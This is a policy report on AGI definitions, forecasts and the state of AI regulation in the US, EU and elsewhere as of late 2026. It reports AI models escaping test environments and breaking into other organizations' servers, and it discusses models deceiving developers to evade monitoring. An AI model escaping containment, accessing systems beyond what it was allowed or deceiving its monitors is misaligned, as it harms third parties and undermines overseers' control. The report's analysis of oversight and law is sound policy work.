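# Are the public and policymakers prepared for AGI-level systems without regulatory guardrails?

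## What "AGI-level", "guardrails" and "prepared" mean

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive work. The term goes back to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud. Shane Legg, who later co-founded what is now Google DeepMind, coined it independently in 2001 (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*). For a long time the term mattered mainly to a small group of researchers. Several of the largest technology companies now say they are trying to build AGI, and a few of their executives say it is here.

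Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, are mostly American, and few binding laws limit what they may build or release. Whether citizens, lawmakers and governments are ready for what these companies build depends partly on facts and partly on how one defines "AGI", "guardrail" and "prepared".

### Three definitions and one model

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, defines AGI in its charter as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". In *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI*, a study for the policy institute RAND Europe, Negele, Juijn and colleagues (2025) think this definition arguably covers most physical labor. A team at Google DeepMind doubts this because OpenAI closed its robotics division in 2021.

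For their own study, Negele and colleagues chose a definition close to OpenAI's but easier to meet: AI that matches or exceeds humans at most economically useful cognitive work. The system can match people rather than outperform them, and it need not do physical work or be autonomous.

In *Position*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2023) proposed a series of levels instead of a single threshold for AGI. A system's level depends on how it compares with people across most cognitive tasks, including "metacognitive" ones such as learning a new skill or knowing when to ask for help. From level 2 upward, the comparison is with adults who have the relevant skill, so a model's English prose is compared only with that of fluent writers of English. The team also placed other people's definitions of AGI on this scale.

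| Level | Performance on most cognitive tasks | Definitions that fit there |
|---|---|---|
| 1, Emerging | Equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better | The view that the chatbots of 2023 were already AGI |
| 2, Competent | At least the median skilled adult | Legg's: a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people typically can |
| 3, Expert | At least the 90th percentile | |
| 4, Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | OpenAI's charter |
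| 5, Superhuman | Better than every human | Superintelligence |

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on September 3, 2026, shows how widely the verdicts can differ. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) lists its scores of 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems; 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests whether a model can operate a computer; and 41.4% on AutomationBench, a test for AI agents (programs that carry out tasks by themselves).

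On Google DeepMind's scale, Astra is past level 1 and arguably at level 2, since the median skilled adult would make no progress on those mathematics problems. Whether it meets the RAND Europe definition is less clear, because that definition counts useful work, much of which consists of routine computer tasks that Astra still fails more than a quarter of the time. (Without a human score on the same tasks, nobody can say whether an office worker would do better.) Astra almost certainly doesn't meet the definition in OpenAI's charter. If physical labor counts, a model that runs only on a computer cannot qualify. Even if physical labor doesn't count, Astra's 41.4% on AutomationBench is hard to reconcile with outperforming people at most jobs.

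These judgments rest on scattered scores because nobody has built a test that would settle the matter. Morris and colleagues declined to say which tasks such a test should include or what share a system must pass. Three years later, Burnell and colleagues, also at Google DeepMind, still found no clear framework for measuring progress. They proposed testing ten faculties, including memory, attention, reasoning and social cognition, but found large gaps in the available tests for several of them and published no scores for any real system. They also proposed comparing systems with a cross-section of adults with at least a high-school education, whereas the earlier paper used people skilled at the task in question. A model could therefore draft a contract better than the median adult in that cross-section but much worse than the median lawyer.

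The phrase "AGI-level system" avoids some of this problem by covering any system with roughly the abilities these definitions describe, whether or not anyone calls it AGI.

### Has it arrived?

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told reporters at Astra's launch that it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, a major partner of OpenAI, wrote a few days later that AGI had arrived. The AGI Society pointed out that neither gave a definition of AGI or a test for it.

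Two Australian researchers disagreed in Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026). Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales expected people to find trivial things an eight-year-old can do but Astra cannot. Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney objected that no definition of AGI is stable enough to support the claim. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term".

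Others think AGI arrived long ago. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, told Musser in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that it came with the first large language models, because a system that has mastered language can attempt an open-ended range of tasks. Ben Goertzel, who helped popularize the term, has used Astra and says it only does things he could do himself, but faster.

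There is less dispute about what the best systems of late 2026 do. OpenAI says Astra fills in online forms, updates customer records, analyzes scientific data, and installs and tests software. Larger feats take many runs and a lot of computing power. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) lists several: a proof that the equations of fluid flow can break down under an outside force, the translation of a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks, and the discovery of nearly a thousand security holes in the Linux operating system, with draft repairs. The fluid-flow proof came from an unreleased OpenAI model stronger than Astra, so the systems the public can try are a poor guide to what exists.

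Astra's weakness is reliability. It achieved near-perfect results in mathematics but scored 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam and 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, two more tests of practical work. Researchers call this unevenness a "jagged frontier".

Lists of things AI cannot do become outdated quickly, though. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar games that a player must work out without instructions. *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark* (Buntz, 2026) reports that every leading model scored below 1% when the test launched. Astra scored 62.7% under the standard setup and 99.9% with software that preserves its hidden reasoning between moves. The foundation that runs the test called this meaningful progress but said it was not claiming Astra was AGI.

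Genewein and colleagues conservatively estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI task falls by at least a factor of four each year. At that rate, a job that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years. Abilities that only a few companies can afford now would be within reach of a small business or a criminal gang, even if the best models stopped improving.

### Outside forecasts

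The most careful recent survey of when AGI might arrive is the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Between April 20 and May 11, the institute polled AI specialists and "superforecasters", people with strong records of predicting events. It set a high bar for AGI: a commercial system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, and cost no more than five times as much as the human. This definition is close to level 3 on Google DeepMind's scale, with a cost limit added.

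The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree, before 2100, that such a system exists. If that happens, the median expert's year is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters said 2047. News stories tend to drop the "if". Multiplying it back in gives roughly a 20% chance by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. (The arithmetic is rough, since the medians come from separate answers.)

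These dates may be too late. The question was when most panelists would agree that AGI exists, and they may not agree until years after it does. The panel also answered before the autumn's models appeared. Even one of its short-range forecasts was nearly met while the survey was still open. Experts predicted that by the end of 2026, AI would complete, with 80% success, software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours. On May 8, a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model reached 3.1 hours. But AI has moved fastest in software, so a forecast about every desk job in the economy may prove more accurate.

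Negele and colleagues, who set a lower bar for AGI and used evidence only up to November 2025, thought it plausible between 2030 and 2040 or even earlier. The difference in definitions probably explains much of the gap between their dates and the panel's 2050. Some officials have given much earlier dates. Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, said in 2025 that she expected AI to approach human reasoning the following year.

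### Guardrails, promises and the timing of rules

A guardrail is a legally binding limit or duty on building or releasing AI. A few US states, the European Union and China already have some. A commitment is a company's voluntary promise. In practice, the two differ in who can enforce them and who can change them.

OpenAI's charter commits it to stop competing with and start helping any other project that shares its values, takes safety seriously and comes close to building AGI first. The charter suggests that a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. But OpenAI decides whether a rival is safety-conscious and whether the odds are better than even, it leaves the details to case-by-case agreements, and it can rewrite the charter. Under a law with the same content, a regulator or a court would make those judgments.

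Rules also differ in when they apply. An advance rule is in place before the system or harm it addresses exists, such as a duty to test whether every new model can help with bioweapons before release. An after-the-fact rule responds to a harm through a lawsuit for damages, a fine, or a new statute passed after a disaster. Lawmakers can also write a conditional rule, which imposes duties only once a specified sign appears, such as a model passing a test of its ability to do AI research unaided.

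Federal preemption, a separate matter with a confusingly similar name, means that a US federal law overrides state laws. A preemption bill could replace state guardrails with stronger national ones or remove them without replacing them, so a politician can favor preemption while opposing every proposed advance rule.

Any rule that takes effect "at AGI" would need a threshold that a court could apply, and the term no longer provides one even in private contracts. AGI was once a contractual trigger in OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft. At the Astra briefing, Brockman said it no longer is and instead called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept" (Siegler, 2026, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*).

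The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026) summarizes a September 2025 meeting of about 80 officials, researchers and industry people at the US Capitol. Panelists broadly agreed that the vagueness of the term "AGI" makes it harder for policymakers to assess risks and respond. As a workable substitute, the federation suggested definitions based on particular abilities, such as automating research and development or working alone over long periods.

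### Four questions about being prepared

Negele and colleagues measure preparedness by whether governments can follow what frontier developers are doing, how strong a country's position is in the AI supply chain, including chips, capital and talent, and whether its policies are coherent and properly funded. They conclude that Europe is underprepared. These criteria suit a study of rivalry between states, but they largely leave out citizens, and a country could do well on the supply chain while having no means of stopping a dangerous release.

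For a question about the public and its lawmakers, four narrower ones are easier to check against evidence:

1. Do people want action? Polls can show this, provided they ask about specific rules and their costs as well as general worry.
2. Do people understand the matter? Surveys can test what they know. Voting behavior shows salience, the weight people give an issue when they choose a candidate, which can be low even when nearly everyone holds an opinion.
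3. Do governments have the capacity to act? State capacity means staff, knowledge, legal powers and money, most of which an outsider can count.
4. Would governments act in time? Only the record can help here: how long officials took to respond to earlier warnings, about AI and about other technologies.

The answers to these questions can differ. Voters may want strict rules from a government that has no one able to inspect a model, or an agency's excellent testers may find a serious danger but have no power to delay the release. Panelists at the Capitol meeting judged that the US government lacked the capacity to respond effectively to more general and autonomous systems. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter rules on AI, funded the meeting, and the guests were probably more worried than the average official, so their judgment needs to be checked against budgets and staff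 numbers.

*The Social Control of Technology* (1980), by David Collingridge, explains why it is hard to act in time. Early in a technology's life, people can still change its course cheaply, but they don't know enough about its effects to know what to change. By the time the harms are plain, industries, habits and jobs have grown up around it, and change is slow and expensive. Collingridge used cars as one example. In the early twentieth century, a British royal commission thought their worst problem was the dust they threw up from untarred roads.

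The dilemma can be read as a case for early rules or for patience, depending on whether the reader is more worried about acting too late to change the technology or about regulating the wrong problem. With AI, the early period may also be short. If a lawmaker had begun drafting a bill when models scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3, scores could have risen past that level before the first committee hearing.

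Collingridge advised preferring decisions that people can easily correct if they turn out to be wrong. Releasing an AI model that runs on the company's own servers is one such decision, because the company can withdraw the model within hours. But once a company publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system), anyone could have a copy, and no later law can recover them all.

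## The rules that bind AI developers in the United States

Congress has passed no law written for frontier AI, but three states have. California's law is in force, and those of New York and Illinois take effect at the start of 2027. All three laws require the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, but none requires a developer to get permission before training or releasing a model. The Commerce Department is the only American authority that has forced a leading model off the market, which it did for part of June 2026 by sending one company a letter under export-control law.

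So American developers face some guardrails, but roughly speaking, nobody has a settled legal power to stop an AGI-level system, and the federal government's improvised substitute is hard to define.

### A voluntary review with an export letter behind it

President Biden's 2023 order on AI made developers tell the government about very large training runs and share the results of safety tests. President Trump revoked it on returning to office in January 2025. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (June 2026) still lists the removal of Biden's AI policies first among the things Trump has done for AI.

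Bullock (2026) writes in *Congress Should Do Something* that administration officials spent months dismissing national security worries about AI. The administration changed course after Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking ability, in April 2026.

The fact sheet describes the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an order Trump signed on June 2. The order told several agencies to build a classified test of how well AI models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses the results to decide whether a model is a "covered frontier model". The developer of a covered model can give the government access for up to 30 days before any outside partner gets it, and the two then choose the first "trusted partners" together. Every step is optional for the developer. An earlier draft gave the government 90 days,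 according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026), but the White House postponed the signing after companies complained of overregulation.

Ten days later the Commerce Department did something much stronger. Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, which is a private notice that a particular export needs a license. As the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains, Anthropic now needed a license before it could give any foreign person access to its Mythos and Fable models, and this included its own foreign employees. Anthropic switched off Mythos 5 and Fable 5 for everyone, as *US Allows Release of Anthropic's AI Model Amid National Security Concerns* (2026) recounts. (An online service can't easily tell which of its users are foreign nationals,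 so a ban on foreigners comes close to a ban on everybody.)

On June 26 the government let more than 100 American organizations use Mythos 5 again, as Albergotti and Smith (2026) first reported in *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. The same day, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of vetted partners, at the government's request. Lutnick withdrew the license requirement on June 30, 18 days after imposing it, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

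CNBC reported in *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (July 2026) that the administration had begun choosing which companies could use the newest models. Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made that choice themselves. A White House official told CNBC that the government does not give approvals for releases.

The order sets up a voluntary framework, but Conner (2026) calls the result a "de facto" licensing system in *The Many Open Questions*. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) likewise write in *The strongest AI bills yet* that a bill requiring approval before release would "in effect" formalize what the administration already does.

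Both descriptions are right. Legally, no statute or published regulation requires developers to get approval before releasing a model. In practice, government requests are hard to refuse, because the Commerce Department can send another letter without warning and every developer has known since June what such a letter can do to its business.

The June order does not stop an agency from requiring licensing or preclearance under authority it has from another law. Section 3(c) provides only that nothing in the section "shall be construed to authorize" such a requirement, and section 5 expressly preserves authority under other laws. Washington Technology read section 3(c) as prohibiting mandatory licensing, but the wording is narrower.

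Commerce's authority to do this under export law is doubtful. Lutnick relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which allows interim controls on emerging technologies, according to *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls*, an earlier report by Cyber Security News. Commerce has fairly regularly sent is-informed letters to companies that sell chips or chipmaking equipment to China, according to the legal site Just Security. Restricting the mere use of an AI model this way was new. The letter covered the models themselves, but users receive the models' output, according to an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog. The essay suggests that Commerce could in principle have put the models on its list of controlled items instead. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls, told a House committee in July that there had been no interagency review of the decision and that the law required none,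 S&P Global (2026) reported.

The review has other gaps. Its test covers only hacking, so a model that is dangerous for another reason could pass. American models with published weights are reportedly exempt (Hess, 2026, *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*). The administration finished the framework in August but had not published it by September 10 (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*) or by mid-October (Conner). The big developers have read it, while open-source developers have largely had to guess what it says, as Stan (2026) complained in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*. Outsiders can't tell what would lead the government to object to a release. The two best-documented cases of the government holding back a model both date from June, so the phrase "in effect" may make the practice sound more routine than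 it is.

### The September accord and its deadlines

On September 29 Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed a two-page accord on safety. Microsoft and Amazon, which also build large models, are not among the six. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control:

1. Each company monitors its models' abilities and alignment (whether they pursue the goals their developers intend) during training and use. This includes risks from hacking, biology and chemistry.
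2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that someone fixes the problems it finds.
3. An outside auditor or evaluator checks the controls again.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them.

The companies also pledged to keep their models from breaking into other people's systems. Models from several of the companies had done this during tests in the preceding months.

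None of this is a guardrail in the sense used here. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that nobody announced a means of enforcement. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing". Its text leaves open turning the measures into law later.

A separate order issued the same day replaces the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence* (2026). Federal agencies are thus supposed to use "super intelligence" for all AI, even a spam filter, while researchers use nearly the same word only for systems far more capable than the best people.

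The Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, also takes its name from the new term. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates for the accord that the six companies and the task force agreed on in early December. By December 31, each company is to form its internal monitoring team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and "aim" to hold a board committee meeting.

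The auditors don't have to finish by any set date, so a company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract. A company that missed the deadline would owe no fine. The dates do at least give reporters and Congress something to check, which the September text did not.

### What California, New York and Illinois require

In 2024 California's legislature passed a much stricter bill, SB 1047. It would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or comparable damage, and required them to be able to shut their models down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September, arguing that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller ones might prove just as dangerous. Partly because of the controversy over SB 1047, later state bills put more weight on transparency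 and less on liability, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025).

SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later, took effect in January 2026. It applies to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations (100 trillion trillion). Most of its duties fall on "large frontier developers", which also have more than $500 million in annual revenue. These companies must publish a framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risk, roughly the risk that a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. They must also publish a report with each new model. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to alert the authorities if somebody is in imminent danger. The law also protects employee whistleblowers. The attorney general can seek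 penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

One provision goes beyond disclosure by making it illegal for a large developer not to follow its own published framework. This is a soft guardrail, because the company decides how strict the framework is and can loosen it later, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The maximum fine is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for any company large enough to owe it.

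New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It uses the same revenue threshold but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026). An office in the state's Department of Financial Services oversees the law. A similar Illinois law, SB 315, takes effect at about the same time. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) describes it as the first state law to require large developers to undergo independent audits every year, beginning in 2028. At least one state will then require large developers to undergo the outside audit that six companies have promised the White House.

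The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three laws as covering transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. They set what a company must write down and disclose, but mostly leave it free to decide what to build.

Even the reporting duty is narrow. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, a "critical safety incident" under the California and New York laws generally involves actual harm, such as a death or an injury. The main exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. If an AI agent broke into another company's servers without hurting anybody or deceiving its developer, the developer might not have to report the break-in to California.

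### Attempts to override the states

Republicans in Congress tried in 2025 to stop states from regulating AI for ten years. When it looked as if Senate budget rules might not allow the measure, the Senate Commerce Committee rewrote it to make compliance a condition of federal broadband money, as Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues* reported. The full Senate then voted 99 to 1 to remove it. That December Trump signed an order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. But an executive order can't repeal a state law, and SB 53 took effect three weeks later.

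The next attempt to override state laws came in June 2026, when Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, circulated a draft called the Great American AI Act. It offered federal rules for frontier developers in exchange for a three-year override of state laws, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The law firm DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* concluded that the draft could override all three state frontier laws but would leave many others alone, such as those on companion chatbots. Bullock thought the draft was the best federal framework proposed so far, but still worse than no law at all because of the preemption.

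Obernolte and Trahan returned on July 23 with a smaller bill, the FRONTIER Act. It would give larger developers heavier duties, including independent audits and incident reports, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Its preemption was narrower, covering only new state laws on audits, incident reporting and risk disclosure, according to the Foundation for American Innovation, which liked the bill. The bill did not get a quick vote. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) found that eleven AI bills left House committees over the summer and none had reached the floor by September 17.

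Trahan has since revised the bill, this time without Obernolte's formal support. By early December it was one of three serious proposals, none of which would override stronger state laws. This is a large change from the previous year and a half, when preemption was the main goal of AI legislation in Washington.

### Three bills that would let the government block a model

All three proposals would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, have advanced models tested, and let the government block dangerous ones. The table follows the comparison by Hashim and colleagues.

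| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsors | Trahan | Sen. Adam Schiff | Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
| Condition for release | No binding federal safety standard, but the government can block a dangerous model | Government approval | The model meets government standards, and the Commerce Secretary can still block it |
| Who tests | Independent organizations | Independent organizations | Government evaluators inside the companies |

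The SAFE AI Act is the strictest of the three and the only one with a Republican sponsor, Maloy. Its sponsors released an outline on November 19 (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). It would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, so a company whose agent hacked a stranger could not escape liability by arguing that it didn't intend the hack. The draft would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests AI models, limit how fast a company's models improve and require a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think CAISI could use these powers to ban fully automated AI research.

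The draft's weakness is that most of its measures would not start for 18 months, although the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost at once. If Congress passed the draft in March 2027, routine testing would probably begin in September 2028.

That is optimistic, because the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and unfinished bills lapse with it. Sponsors will have to reintroduce them in the new Congress, which Democrats will control. Duball reported in September that Trump still opposed federal legislation. If he vetoed a bill, overriding the veto would take a two-thirds vote in each chamber.

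Some proposals might weaken the government's position. In October Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it would make blocking a dangerous release legally harder than it is today. That is possible only because the present arrangement is so vague. Officials can now pressure companies and rely on export law, so a statute that spelled out a narrow power to block models might leave them with less power than they have.

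### Laws that were not written for AI

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) polices unfair and deceptive business practices in nearly every industry. If an AI company advertises safeguards it doesn't have, the FTC can act without any new law. In 2026 it subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, reportedly for documents on safety incidents and safeguards (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). Later in October, it also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios (*The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*).

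The FTC doesn't approve products in advance, but its remedies can be severe. In 2021 it made the photo app Everalbum delete facial-recognition models built with photos that users had not properly agreed to share. It could conceivably order a company to delete a frontier model, but only after showing that the company broke the law, and probably long after the model's release.

People harmed by AI can also sue. Product liability law makes manufacturers pay for injuries that their defective products cause, and courts are still working out whether AI counts as a product. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a mother proceed with a product liability claim against the chatbot company Character.AI over her son's suicide.

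A class action over the hacking of the AI company Hugging Face by OpenAI's models raises a question closer to AGI, which is whether a developer can defend itself by saying its AI acted autonomously. The plaintiffs, who rely on a California computer-crime law, argue that OpenAI can't, Duball reports. Anthropic has warned investors of "significant and unpredictable legal claims" and that it is unclear which laws apply to harm from chatbots.

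Criminal law fits such cases less well. The June order directs the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. But the main federal hacking statute punishes intentional access, and when an AI agent gets out of a test environment and into someone's servers, it may be that no one intended the access.

### One model, from training to release

Suppose one of the six signatories starts training an AGI-level model in February 2027. The developer doesn't need anyone's permission, and now that Trump has revoked Biden's order, it has no general duty to tell the federal government. State law requires it to have a safety framework and, at least in California, to follow that framework. If the model deceives its developers during training to get around their monitoring, in a way that clearly raises the risk of a catastrophe, the developer must report this to California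 within 15 days and to New York within 72 hours. Deception in a test designed to provoke it doesn't count. Neither law sets up a procedure for halting the training.

By June, thousands of copies are doing the company's own AI research. The public has never seen the model, but this may be the riskiest stage for a system that can improve its successors. Almost no binding rules apply to it. California's SB 53 requires the company's framework to cover the dangers of internal use, and the company must send the state a summary of its assessments, normally every three months. An official alarmed by a summary can check whether the company has followed its framework, but SB 53 gives the official no power to order the copies switched off. The Commerce Department could interfere indirectly, since its 2026 letter covered foreign employees and many AI researchers are foreign nationals. The SAFE AI Act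 would require government testing at this stage.

One of the copies then gets out of a test environment and takes files from another company's server. Nobody is hurt and the model hides nothing from its developer, so California may never receive a report. The other company can sue if it finds out.

In August the company prepares to release the model. It can offer the model to the government for testing but doesn't have to. If it does, an AGI-level model would almost certainly count as "covered", because these systems are best at writing and breaking software. Officials then get up to 30 days with it. The company's outside auditor may also object, but under the accord the auditor reports to a committee of the board, and the board can release the model anyway.

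If the government wants to stop the release and the company refuses, the Commerce Secretary can send another export letter. In 2026 that was enough to take two models offline for every user. It might not be enough again, because the letter restricted access by foreign nationals, and a company that had learned to verify citizenship could keep serving Americans while it challenged the letter in court.

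Otherwise the company publishes its transparency report and releases the model to the public. From then on it must report critical incidents, and the FTC, state attorneys general and injured customers can sue it.

The rules are weakest when a company publishes a model's weights, a release that no one can undo. American open-weight models reportedly fall outside the federal review, and export rules have long exempted most freely downloadable software. California would still require the company's framework and report, but the only federal power that has held back a model might not apply.

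## The rules in the European Union, China and other countries

Since August 2, 2026, the European Union has had a regulator with clear statutory power to take a frontier model off the market. The United States has no such regulator. The European Commission's AI Office can inspect the most advanced models, require a developer to withdraw one, and fine the developer. China screens chatbots before the public can use them, mostly for forbidden content. South Korea's law covers frontier models but sets tiny fines, while Japan and Britain rely on cooperation.

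Nearly all of these powers were designed for models that reach customers. A company that built an AGI-level system and kept it in-house would face few clear limits anywhere.

### What the AI Act asks of general-purpose models

Most of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates uses of AI, such as software that screens job applicants. A separate chapter covers general-purpose models, the kind behind ChatGPT. According to the Commission press release *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, every provider of such a model must document how it works, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training material. These requirements would do little to protect people from a dangerous model.

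The heavier duties apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes this risk in any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold, and the Commission can add other models. Computing power is a crude measure of risk, but it is easy to check. Providers of these models must test them, reduce the risks they find, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The risks include chemical and biological weapons, hacking and loss of control, in which an AI acts outside human direction and people cannot promptly stop it.

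Providers must also notify the European Commission once they know they are developing such a model, according to the Commission's guidance on its new powers. The Commission should therefore learn of large training runs that developers have no general duty to report to the US government.

A voluntary code of practice fills in the details, and companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the Act. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, a signatory must write a safety framework before releasing a model and must decide whether the risks are acceptable before proceeding with development or release. The company proposes its own definition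 of "acceptable", as it does in California, but in Europe a regulator can dispute it.

The code also covers more kinds of incidents than California's law. It gives a company five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving its model, even if nobody is hurt. Such breaches include the model copying its own weights elsewhere.

### The powers in force since August

The AI Office can now demand information, access a model and its source code to evaluate it, require a company to reduce a risk, and have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. Fines go up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with $50 billion in revenue could be fined up to $1.5 billion, compared with California's maximum of $1 million per violation.

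The Act does not require companies to get a licence or wait for approval before releasing these models, so the AI Office has to find a reason to object. In its guidance, the Commission calls technical talks with developers the "first tool of choice" and reserves the formal powers for cases where talks aren't enough.

Market restriction also has a practical weakness. Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin told Soares (2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*) that a provider can say it has replaced the offending model with a different one. Pandit would rather regulators spell out the precautions they can require, such as cutting a model's internet access until the company fixes a safety problem.

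The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law in force since July 27, postponed the AI Act's rules for high-risk uses. The rules on hiring, credit and similar decisions moved from August 2026 to December 2027, and those on AI inside regulated products such as medical devices moved to August 2028. The duties on frontier models stayed on schedule. The amendment also strengthened the AI Office. It now has sole charge, with some exceptions, of AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and it can inspect the premises of the companies that make them.

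### Does the Act reach a model still in testing?

The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 had escaped from a test environment. Anthropic and Google later reported that their models had each entered the systems of three outside organizations during tests. These break-ins raised a legal question that the Act's drafters had probably not considered.

Article 2(8) of the EU AI Act exempts "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before the company places it on the market or puts it into service. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to such activity, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). He thought it a stretch to call an escape from a test "putting into service". Gianmarco Gori of the Vrije Universiteit Brussel considers the question less settled.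 He told Soares that the Act is product legislation, centred on when a product enters the market, and that there is no consensus on what the AI Office may do before then.

The Commission reads the law more broadly. It told Soares that the duty to reduce systemic risks applies "across the entire lifecycle of the model", beginning with its main training run. An unnamed Commission official was more cautious, telling Euronews that the AI Office won't enforce the Act in the testing phase but can act once a model escapes and affects the EU market. The Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

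These two statements are consistent if the company eventually sells the model, because its duties then also cover training, and a regulator can ask afterwards what it did to keep the model contained. They are hard to reconcile if the company never sells it, since the Act's duties fall on providers, and a company becomes a provider by placing a model on the market or putting it into service.

The only exception to the exemption is "testing in real world conditions", which the Act defines as a planned trial of a system for its intended purpose. An agent's accidental break-in to a real server hardly qualifies. On the text alone, Scannell has the better argument about the tests themselves, while the Commission has a decent one about inadequate precautions by companies that already sell systemic-risk models in Europe.

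Euronews reported in October, in *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), that the AI Office had judged the documents volunteered by OpenAI and Anthropic insufficient and sent both companies formal requests for information. The requests partly concern whether models run in environments they cannot break out of, according to Constantin (2026) in *'AI must remain under human direction'*. Stanciuc (2026) writes in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that formal investigations could open in December or slip to January. People familiar with the plans said the Commission might treat the break-ins as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The Commission's spokesperson confirmed only that it was assessing the companies' replies.

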